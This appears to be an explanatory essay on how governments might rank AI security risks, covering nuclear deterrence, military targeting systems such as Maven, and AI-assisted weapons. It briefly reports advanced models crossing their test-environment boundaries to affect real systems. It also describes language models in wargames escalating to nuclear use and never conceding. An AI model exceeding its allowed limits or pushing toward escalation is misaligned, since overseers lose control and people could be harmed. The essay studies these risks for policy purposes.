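# Which AI risks should governments put first? Strategic dangers, present harms and weapons within terrorists' reach

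## Why governments must rank AI risks, and three ways to do it

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects national security in several ways. Armed forces use it to analyse intelligence and suggest targets. Criminals and state hackers use it to break into computer systems. Some biologists fear that a chatbot could help an amateur turn a pathogen into a weapon, and some scholars of nuclear strategy fear that faster machines will leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. No government has enough specialists, money or diplomatic influence to work equally hard on all of these, so officials have to decide which to put first. The decision is hard partly because some of the dangers are already doing damage, while others have never happened and may never happen.

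### Risk as probability times impact

Risk managers use the word "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means anything bad that might happen. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). The usual way to combine them is to multiply. If *p* is the chance of an event within some period and *h* is the harm it would do, the risk is *p × h*, the harm to expect on average. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, points out that the international risk-management standard, ISO 31000, advises organisations to rank risks by this product and to spread their effort in proportion to it.

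The formula's ranking can depend on a probability that nobody can check, as some invented figures show. Suppose AI-assisted fraud has a 90% chance of costing a country £2 billion next year, and an AI-related military accident has a 1% chance of costing it £500 billion. The expected losses are £1.8 billion and £5 billion, so the accident comes first. If the chance of the accident is 0.1%, its expected loss falls to £0.5 billion and fraud comes first. A fraud office can check its estimate against last year's records, but no such records exist for the accident, so competent analysts could defend either 1% or 0.1%.

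Waiting for better figures also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

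Governments are also short of people. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three role-playing sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played Cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had backed and funded. The players had no trustworthy way to test the model, so they relied on the developer's account of its dangers. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not triage. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the players also spent time debating whether they faced one.

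These were simulations in three rich countries, but a wider review supports the same conclusion. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most did relatively well on laws and institutions and worse on technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Such a government has too few people to act on every risk and lacks the measurements it needs to decide where to assign them.

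### Three rankings

A government can put AI's security risks in order in at least three ways, and each brings a different risk to the top.

Ranking by strategic impact puts first the risks that could most damage peace between states, however unlikely they are. For example, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) describes how military AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system. It can shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. An autonomous system capable of attacking an opponent's nuclear forces could also threaten its second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to strike first. No such war has occurred, but officials who rank this way still put the risk first because a nuclear exchange would do far more harm than any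 other risk on their list.

An official who ranks by present harm, putting first the risks already causing documented damage, would place cyberattacks higher. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in real operations. Officials can also use the imperfect counts that the World Internet Conference reproduces from a monitor run by the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies: about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monitor collects media reports on everything from deepfake fraud to disputes over automated decisions, so a rise in the count may partly reflect more coverage.

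Ranking by accessibility means putting first the dangerous tools that small groups could most easily obtain and use. The standard example is AI that could help people develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A tool moves up this ranking when it gets cheaper, requires less skill or becomes free to download, even if nobody has yet used it to kill.

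All three methods simplify the calculation of *p × h*. Ranking by strategic impact uses *h* and largely ignores *p*, so any sufficiently terrible scenario can rank near the top. Under ranking by present harm, *p* is close to one because the damage is already happening, and officials estimate *h* from records. This method can miss unprecedented disasters, because there are no records of them. Ranking by accessibility uses one factor in *p*, the number of people able to carry out an attack. Officials must still judge separately how many of those people would want to attack and how much harm they would do.

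Officials can also combine the criteria. The World Internet Conference sorts risks on two scales. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Both are matters of judgement, with no numerical threshold. The scheme leaves out military AI, so officials can't use it to weigh a wave of cyberattacks against a nuclear crisis. It is more useful for choosing a response. It assigns rapid response to harm that is urgent but local, long-term monitoring to harm that builds slowly across a society, and testing before release to harm that could spread quickly and prove hard to undo. All other risks get routine management.

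### The size of a risk and the good an action does

Ranking risks by size is different from ranking actions by the good they do. An action's value depends on how much expected harm it removes for the resources it uses. Suppose one risk carries an expected harm of 100 units and another carries 10, and a ministry has one team to assign. If the team could cut the larger risk by 1% or the smaller by 30%, it would remove one unit of harm or three, so it would do more good on the smaller risk. If a diplomatic opening let the team cut the larger risk by 5%, it would remove five units, and the larger risk would become the better choice even though neither risk had grown or shrunk before the team acted.

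In the second round of the European exercises, for example, Shamir and colleagues introduced an open-weight rival to FlowGPT with equal capabilities and few safety constraints. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so its maker can no longer control its use. The threat was at least as serious as before, but officials had lost their leverage because no single company could cut off the criminals' access. In that position, officials may do more good by spending their time protecting hospitals and power networks than by negotiating with a developer.

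Saeri and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, which asks separately how severe a risk is, who is most vulnerable to it and who is responsible for addressing it. They divide responsibility into the capability to address a risk, the obligation to do so, and causal influence, meaning that harm follows if the actor does nothing. An actor can be well equipped to address one AI risk and poorly equipped to address another, so a very severe risk may be mainly for someone else to address.

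### The RAND Europe study of 2024

In March 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence and its Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned a study of military AI from RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) asked which risks and opportunities nations should care about most and act on first, "given finite time, resources and possible levers of influence".

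The team had one month for this scoping study. They listed 1,500 publications, cut the list to about 200 and read those. They also interviewed 54 officials and experts for up to an hour each, and used material from seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries. Most interviewees worked for organisations in the UK. They included civil servants from the two ministries that had commissioned the work and staff of companies such as BAE Systems, Palantir and Google DeepMind. The resulting list is a good guide to what worried people close to British defence policy in the spring of 2024, but a weaker guide to how other governments saw the risks.

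The team sorted impacts into three classes, defined by the kind of contest in which a country would suffer. A *significant* impact could put it at a disadvantage in sub-threshold competition, the hostile activity that stops short of open war. A *severe* impact could put it at a disadvantage in a conventional war. A *catastrophic* impact could bring catastrophe or a threat to existence itself. None of the classes has a figure attached for deaths or money. The team then named ten priority issues:

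| Level | Priority issues |
|---|---|
| National | Economic disruption and warfare; information manipulation, such as deepfakes; changes to defence productivity, mass and lethality |
| International, by type of actor | Erosion of the rules-based international order and its institutions; AI-enabled repression and its export; more powerful non-state actors, for example with bioweapons |
| International, by type of conflict | The balance between military offence and defence; the dynamics of escalation; effects on nuclear weapons |
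| Wider trend | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and the chance that its goals would not align with human ones |

From these, Black and colleagues chose four groups as potentially the most impactful. One was information manipulation, which could mislead military commanders in a crisis as well as voters. Another was the empowerment of non-state actors, who in the worst case could gain new tools of mass destruction. A third combined the offence–defence balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence, because the team judged their effects to be interlinked. The last was the safety and security risk of any future AGI. The team ranked domestic disruption, damage to the international order and the spread of repression lower, but still regarded them as major concerns.

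The four groups clearly cover both strategic impact and accessibility, and deepfakes were already in circulation. The team never had to trade one kind of concern against another, because an issue could qualify in either of two ways. It could have significant or severe effects in the short to medium term, or it could have catastrophic effects that might arrive only in the long term, provided the stakes were high and an international response would take years to build. A minister with only one team to assign could find good reasons in the list for several different choices.

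The researchers deliberately left probability out of their assessment. They argued that multiplying probability by impact makes sense when analysts have high confidence in their projections of both. They had confidence in neither for military AI, because it was uncertain how the technology would develop and how quickly armed forces would absorb it. They saw more initial promise in methods that look for choices likely to hold up across many plausible futures, but they had only a month, which was too short to apply those methods properly. So they called the assessment "initial (and tentative)" and urged governments to carry out a fuller one and keep it up to date.

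That caution was sensible, but the way the team filled the gap risks repeating a problem they set out to correct. Black and colleagues complain that debate about military AI dwells on a few high-profile subjects, such as lethal autonomous weapons and AGI, at the expense of others. Yet they drew their own priorities from the prominent themes in the interviews and the literature, and they included AGI as highly prominent, "if contentious". The problem does not affect the whole list, though, since autonomous weapons have no entry of their own among the ten.

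The study also rejects the choice between existential risks and nearer ones as a "false dichotomy", arguing that major governments and technology firms together should have the resources and political bandwidth for both. That may well be true, but it is less help to a single ministry with a handful of specialists. The researchers also assume that somebody has to choose when they ask about finite time and resources.

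The list dates from 2024, when Black and colleagues described AGI as largely theoretical. By November 2026, the World Internet Conference could cite cases in which advanced models had crossed the intended boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. These cases fall some way short of AGI with goals of its own, but they give analysts incidents to study, whereas the RAND team had to rely mostly on argument. The study's lead author returns to many of the same concerns in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026), including the offence–defence balance, proliferation and the empowerment of non-state actors. On AGI, the chapter discusses the danger to international peace from an escalating race to build it. That danger would exist even if the finished system did exactly what its makers wanted.

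## Ranking by strategic impact: AI and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that a country which launches a nuclear attack will suffer one in return. AI could weaken that expectation even when it works correctly. A sensor accurate enough to find an opponent's hidden missiles might frighten that opponent more than an unreliable sensor would.

The argument for putting this risk first is that nuclear war is the largest harm under consideration, AI can make it more likely, the agreements that might help take years to negotiate, and nobody can undo a failure of deterrence.

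The premise about harm is the easiest to defend. The United States has about 3,700 warheads and China about 600, according to the AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). An engineered pandemic might conceivably kill as many people as a nuclear war, so which of the two should rank first is debatable, but fraud and hacking would kill far fewer people than either.

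The history of talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, suggests that international rules take years to negotiate. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, notes that a UN expert group has met since 2017 to discuss these weapons and has produced no binding agreement. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that UN talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop rules by 2028. If governments wait for a near-disaster before they start negotiating, the rules could arrive a decade after it.

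Because a nuclear war cannot be undone, officials have to learn about the risk from near misses, simulations and reasoning about causes. After a cyberattack, by contrast, they can restore the systems, study the intrusion and do better next time.

Most of the argument depends on the remaining claim, that AI can make nuclear war more likely, but this claim has less direct evidence than any of the others.

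### Better sensing and the incentive to strike first

A country's ability to retaliate depends largely on hiding some of its nuclear weapons. Submarines are the best hiding place because they are hard to detect. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The following decade would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went to sea, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

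Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not predict dates. The illustration assumes that faster research turns into working equipment equally fast. A navy would still have to build the sensors, place them across an ocean and keep them running. An attacker would also need to locate nearly all the submarines at about the same time, since even one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

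Sensing matters even to a government that does not want a war, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the government believes that its rival will attack with probability *p*. If it waits and the attack comes, it loses *S*. If it strikes first, it loses *F*, the damage that the rival's surviving forces would do in retaliation. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *p × S*, while striking first costs *F* for certain. Striking first is the smaller loss when

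*p × S > F*, or *p > F/S*.

Let *S*, the harm from being hit first, be 100. If most of the rival's forces would survive a first strike, attacking first is almost as bad, so let *F*, the harm from attacking first, be 90. The threshold *F*/*S* is 0.9, so striking first makes sense only if the government is more than 90% sure of an attack. Suppose that AI, by combining satellite, radar and underwater data, lets a first strike destroy more of the rival's forces. *F* falls to 40 and the threshold to 0.4. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50% would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

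Even imperfect sensors could have this effect. If the government thought there was an 80% chance that they worked (*F* = 40) and a 20% chance that they had missed too much (*F* = 90), its expected loss from striking would be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50. The threshold would be 0.5, still far below the original 0.9.

The rival can make the same calculation, and once it realises that its forces are vulnerable, it has more reason to expect an attack. It might put missiles on higher alert, move them, or give junior officers permission to launch if they lose contact with headquarters. The first government could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack and raise its estimate of *p*, so both sides could move closer to striking even if neither wanted a war.

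Real leaders do not simply compare expected losses. A loss of 40 on this scale could still mean several destroyed cities, and a president might refuse to accept that certain loss to avoid a worse one that might never happen. AI could also push *F* back up by helping the side that is hiding, such as by designing better decoys or planning less predictable submarine patrols. The example shows the direction of the effect of better sensing if hiding does not improve as well.

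### False warnings, intrusions and lost time

Other mechanisms work mainly by changing *p*, a leader's belief that an attack is coming. Garcia warns that building AI into nuclear command and control could make false alarms more likely. A system that learns from data can behave unpredictably when its inputs differ from its training examples. No nuclear-armed state has launched a nuclear attack on another, so developers of warning software have to rely on tests, simulations and peacetime data. The software may therefore mistake an unusual but harmless event for an attack.

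Someone could also plant the misleading evidence on purpose. AI Frontiers describes recent Chinese wargames on how to "break intelligence", in which each side uses AI to try to distort what the other perceives. It adds that AI-made fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Those fakes were images spread online, and it would be much harder to fool a missile-warning network that can check radar against satellites. A fake could still matter if it shaped how leaders interpreted an ambiguous alarm.

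False warnings are more dangerous when sensing has already weakened deterrence. Suppose a faulty alert raises a government's estimate of *p* from 0.05 to 0.5. If the threshold for attacking is 0.9, the government would wait and probably discover the mistake. But if sensing has lowered the threshold to 0.4, the same error would make an attack look sensible.

An intruder inside nuclear command and control could suppress a real warning or forge one. Cutting the link that carries the order to retaliate would stop the missiles from being fired, which for an attacker is nearly as good as destroying them. AI adds to this danger because it can help people find software flaws and because, as Garcia points out, putting AI into these systems creates new vulnerabilities. Outsiders have little evidence about how exposed the systems are, since any government that found an intruder would have good reason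 to keep it secret.

Leaders need time to correct a mistaken estimate. AI Frontiers estimates that they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Boost-glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. Defenders detect them later and could have less than ten minutes. Infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches such a weapon, so countries with these satellites should lose less time than countries relying on radar.

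Even so, haste impairs judgement. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas raised. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the frantic early days, and the president's advisers had time to discard them. AI could restore some of this time by analysing sensor data faster, provided commanders use the minutes saved to check rather than to act sooner.

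Arms races worsen all these dangers by adding weapons and suspicion. AI Frontiers argues that an AI race may be especially tense because leaders think in terms of total victory or defeat. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but its leaders might not feel safe with 16% of America's AI capability, because they might fear that a rival who moved ahead would stay ahead forever.

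AI is also harder to count than missiles. Even if analysts knew the size of an opponent's data centres, they could not tell how well its software would perform in battle. In the 1950s Americans believed first in a "bomber gap" and then in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, but AI Frontiers says belief in both contributed to the Cuban crisis. Garcia similarly argues that when states hide their military AI today, their rivals tend to assume the worst.

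The historical comparison does not settle how dangerous the AI race will be. Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Germany launched 17, and AI Frontiers counts their naval race among the causes of the First World War. Yet Germany never fell so far behind that it had to give up. An arms race can evidently contribute to war even when second place is tolerable, so the claim that only the winner of an AI race benefits may matter less to the argument than it first appears.

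### What language models did in nuclear wargames

Most of this reasoning concerns sensors, networks and missiles. Researchers have also used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to test how AI would behave in the role of a leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

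The models played leaders of two nuclear superpowers. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other, whose leader was inclined to take risks. The 21 games covered seven kinds of crisis, including disputes over alliances, competition for resources and fear of a first strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

On every turn each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The options had verbal descriptions but no numbers, so the models had to infer which were more extreme. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and told only that model that the action was accidental.

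In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield. In 76% of games, the conflict reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full nuclear war was rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a crisis about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the maximum.

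No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. Nuclear threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the 268 moves at or above the level of nuclear signalling. The one game without nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2, which played for 40 turns and never went beyond signalling.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure from those of the story. Even so, a model's caution in an unhurried exercise is weak evidence that it would be cautious in a crisis.

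The games are much weaker evidence about governments. No people played the same scenarios for comparison. Losing had no consequences for a model, and every game ended with a winner, which may have made concession look like defeat. The instructions also described one of the leaders as a risk-taker. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and asks whether other languages might make a model more restrained. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

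Press coverage has made the main result sound stronger than it is. AI Frontiers writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, so a twenty-turn game with a single tactical strike counts as much as a game with many.

Earlier studies suggest that the aggression was not a fluke. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' behaviour. Another test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. This work gives defence ministries good reason to test a model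 before using it to analyse a crisis, but it does not show how likely any government is to take a model's advice on nuclear weapons.

### Would any state let AI launch?

According to AI Frontiers, no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an opponent might trick it with false inputs. Political leaders are also reluctant to give up control of their most important decisions. In China, authority over nuclear weapons rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI to make nuclear decisions.

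This is a strong argument against the film plot in which a computer starts a nuclear war, but one Cold War case qualifies it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Perimeter was not fully automated, since officers in a bunker still had to complete the launch, but it shows that fear of a first strike can push a state to give up some control in advance. Better sensing could revive that fear.

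AI Frontiers also doubts, probably correctly, that leaders would ask an AI whether to launch, or follow its advice against their own judgement. But AI can affect the decision without being consulted. Armed forces already use it to analyse intelligence and suggest conventional targets, and a leader may receive conclusions without knowing that software has filtered them. Every mechanism described above can operate with a human making the final choice, and AI Frontiers likewise concludes that AI is making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war.

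### Promises of human control

Governments have made their clearest promises about the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which they were already unlikely to delegate to AI. On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. AI Frontiers reports that Section 1638 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

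The US–China wording would still allow AI to produce the warning that a president acts on. France and Britain go further. In a policy the resolution also quotes, they promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" should cover at least some of the analysis a leader receives before deciding. How much it covers depends on which actions the two governments consider critical.

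The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that all the nuclear-weapon states either voted against the resolution or abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists eight states that opposed the text in the earlier committee vote: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the UK and the US.

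France, Britain and the United States opposed a resolution on human control even though each had already endorsed human control in some form. One likely reason is that the resolution goes further than their earlier commitments. A government can promise that a person will always decide whether to launch and still reject UN rules on how it runs its warning systems. The vote suggests that all three will resist outside rules on those systems, where AI is more likely to cause trouble, but it is poor evidence that any of them plans to automate a launch.

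Opposition to a broader UN resolution on AI in the military domain has also grown. Garcia records a vote of 165 to 2 in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a year later the committee approved a new version by 166 to 5, with five abstentions. Support remained almost universal, but the opponents now included the United States and Russia, the two states whose cooperation matters most.

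Agreements outside the UN have been voluntary. Over 50 states have endorsed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Summits on responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024 also produced principles, but Garcia points out that a country faces no penalty for ignoring any of them.

The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026 followed the same pattern. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the US and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether future rules would be binding. In early December the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over nuclear arms, but Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) notes that the nuclear powers stayed away. States without nuclear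 weapons can easily win these votes, but they have little direct influence over how the weapons work.

AI Frontiers recommends that governments instead negotiate over weapons that shorten decision time, starting with hypersonic missiles. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what software does inside a command centre. But such an agreement would not protect submarines from better sensors, and the states that own hypersonic missiles would have to agree to limit them.

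### How much difference AI makes

A sceptic can accept all these mechanisms and still doubt that AI changes the risk of nuclear war much, because wars grow out of disputes over territory, alliances and the survival of governments. AI Frontiers quotes a study that judges AI "unlikely to have material impact" on nuclear command and control, because those systems have used automation for decades without becoming autonomous.

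The first-strike example partly supports the sceptic. If a government thinks there is a 5% chance of attack, it will wait whether the threshold is 0.9 or 0.4. AI changes the decision only when a crisis has already pushed fear of attack well above its normal level. But such crises do happen, and deterrence exists to get states through them. In a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4 would remove much of the room for error, even if AI played no part in starting it.

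A harder problem is that the numbers in such arguments are guesses. Nobody outside a few governments knows how well each side can track the other's submarines, and nobody knows how likely a frightened leader will think an attack is. None of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence in predicting the future. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

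Defenders of the strategic ranking can reply that they only need to know the direction of the change. If *F* falls while everything else stays the same, striking first becomes more tempting, whatever the exact values. But everything else may not stay the same, because AI might improve hiding as well as finding, or catch false alarms that a tired operator would have missed. The UN resolution says that AI might also help to verify disarmament. Some of these effects would make war less likely, and nobody has shown convincingly whether they will outweigh the effects that make it more likely.

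The uncertainty is a reason to study each mechanism separately. Experts who cannot estimate the yearly chance of an AI-related nuclear war may still be able to judge whether submarines are becoming easier to find, or how many minutes a new missile cuts from a defender's time to respond. They can also test warning software with unusual inputs and count how often it raises a false alarm. A nuclear-armed government could use these results to decide which precautions to fund first, but it would still need an estimate of the overall risk to decide how much money to move from defending against cyberattacks.

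Some precautions are easy enough to adopt that a government can justify them without such an estimate. For example, it could require a second, independent source before an AI-generated warning reaches a leader. It would want much better evidence before rebuilding a submarine fleet because sensors might improve by 2040.

### When the race itself is the danger

In a wider version of the strategic view, the main danger is the competition to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Pruet and colleagues discuss *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that states would find it intolerable for a rival to use AI to dominate everyone else or to lose control of its own AI.

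Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect these fears to produce a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

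The comparison is weaker when states have to recognise an attack, because a nuclear strike is unmistakable but progress towards superintelligence could be gradual and partly secret. A rival might therefore sabotage an ordinary project by mistake or notice a dangerous one too late. The sabotaged state might also have nuclear weapons and treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war.

The first-strike calculation shows how that could go wrong. Let *p* now be the chance that a rival will achieve lasting dominance, *S* the harm of living under it, and *F* the harm to the attacker from striking the rival's AI projects first, including any retaliation. Attacking seems worthwhile when *p* is above *F*/*S*. If *F* is 40 and leaders put *S* at 400 instead of 100, that threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.1. They might then attack if they thought the rival had a 15% chance of lasting dominance. Whether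 the race becomes that dangerous depends partly on whether superintelligence would give one country permanent control, and partly on whether leaders believe that it would.

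## Ranking by present harm: AI decision support in military targeting

Ranking by present harm starts with damage that has already occurred. Officials can ask who suffered, how often and through which mistakes, and give priority to the risks that have done the most harm. The case for putting nuclear dangers first depends on probabilities that nobody can check, and ranking by present harm avoids part of that problem.

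One advantage of ranking risks by present harm is that investigators can name the victims. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has named at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A government responsible for such a strike owes the families an explanation and a change of practice.

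Documented cases also let officials test a rule before they adopt it, which they cannot do for a rule about superintelligence. If somebody proposes requiring analysts to check every building against a recent satellite image before adding it to a target list, officials can review earlier strikes and count the mistakes the rule would have caught.

Governments also have reason to act soon, because armed forces write contracts, train staff and set expectations around the software they have. The Maven Smart System is the main American system for recommending targets. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that the Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, within weeks of the Minab strike. That status gives Maven a long-term place in the armed forces, and changing how officers use it will get harder once a generation of them has learned to work at its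 speed.

The main objection to ranking by present harm is that the most visible harm isn't necessarily the worst. Suppose AI adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, more than sixty times the number who died at Minab. Visibility can also distort comparisons between present harms, since a strike on a school draws investigators while one on a remote farm may leave no record.

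Defenders of this ranking therefore cannot rely only on the size of present harms. Their stronger arguments are that these harms can be estimated more reliably and that a government can often do more about them. A defence ministry can change its own targeting procedures by issuing an order, but it needs a rival's cooperation to make a nuclear crisis safer.

Evidence of harm from AI in military targeting often arrives very late, so governments can face the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, between acting too early and waiting too long, even when the harm is already happening. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, helicopters fired on a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two farm workers and maiming a third. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's software had detected the vehicle after human observers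 missed it. The public learned this only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so a government that waited for good evidence would have waited seven years while the software spread.

Some measures partly avoid the dilemma because they produce evidence. For example, a government could require its forces to record which strikes used AI recommendations and what the reviewer checked. This would take little effort, and officials could drop the rule if it proved useless.

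### From sensor data to a list of targets

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. Maven began in 2017 as a tool for sorting drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a much broader system today.

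The process starts with satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications. Computer-vision software, trained on large numbers of example images, marks objects that look like vehicles or other military equipment. Maven then combines the sources on one map. If a radar signal comes from the same place as a truck in a satellite photograph, for instance, the truck is more likely to be carrying an air-defence radar.

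The operator can ask for targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries or communications centres, and the system lists them in order of strategic importance. For each one, it can suggest which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munitions. After the strike it processes damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

Since late 2024 Maven has also used Anthropic's language model Claude. Accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents for the wider system.

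Humans can intervene at several points. Analysts choose fixed sites, such as military bases, long before a war, and military lawyers check the list. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally look at these targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. There is less time to review moving targets. Commanders can also have staff check the intelligence behind a target, an optional step called target vetting. A commander then decides whether to attack.

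That decision can become a formality when there are many targets. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day strikes one every 86 seconds on average. Ten reviewers working twelve-hour shifts would have about seven minutes per target. A real headquarters has more staff, and lawyers will have examined many of the targets years earlier, but the time available for each target still falls as the list grows.

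Reviewers may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, who warned that approval "could end up just being a mere formality".

Some invented figures show how volume and bias combine. Suppose a headquarters considers 100 targets a day, 5% of them are wrong, and careful reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. Five targets are wrong and one gets through. Then suppose software raises the number to 1,000 a day with the same share of errors, but hurried reviewers catch only 20%. Fifty targets are wrong and forty get through, which is forty times as many mistakes from ten times as many targets.

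Extra review time does not help much if the reviewer sees only the data that misled the system. If the system relied on an outdated record, a reviewer who checks its recommendation against the same record will find that the two agree. A useful check needs a second source, such as a new photograph or a local map.

### Gaza and Ukraine

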